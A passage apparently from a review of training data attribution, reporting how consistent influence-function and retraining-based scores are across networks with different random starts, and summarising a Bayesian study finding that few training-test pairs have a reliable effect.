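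The highest scores were more consistent than the rest. When two networks differed only in their starting parameters, their top tenths of training digits overlapped by 26%, compared with about 10% by chance. Averaging over 20 networks made the retraining results for digits much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.595 between two separate averages. Averaging didn't help the influence scores, for which the correlation was 0.005. K and Søgaard computed the inverse Hessian exactly, but small changes in damping still altered the scores considerably.

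The plain product of gradients was far more consistent, with correlations of 0.782 for digits and 0.617 for letters when the starting parameters differed. But a consistent score can still be inaccurate. For example, one based only on whether two labels match would be the same in every run but would miss all the reversals that the Hessian can reveal. Paulo and colleagues' scores for language models also agreed much better between runs, probably because each run started from the same pretrained model and each score combined many answers.

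In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat the effect of removing an example as a random quantity with an average and a spread. They trained ten networks with each example and ten without it, and kept the last five saved versions of each. They then tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero.

For a set of 150 handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the order of the data varied but 0.331 when the starting parameters varied. For 500 photographs, the corresponding averages were 0.487 and 0.692. An average of about 0.5 would be normal if no example had any consistent effect. The true p-values may be higher, because the test treats all 2,500 pairings of saved networks as independent although they come from only 20 training runs.

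Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would often have the wrong sign for a particular training run. Suppose removing an example raises the test loss by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. If the effects are normally distributed, removing the example will lower the loss in about 42% of runs. Nguyen and colleagues found that few pairs of training and test images had a consistent effect, and they recommend trusting influence estimates only for those pairs. Identifying them requires training several networks with and without the example, which is the retraining that influence functions are meant to avoid.
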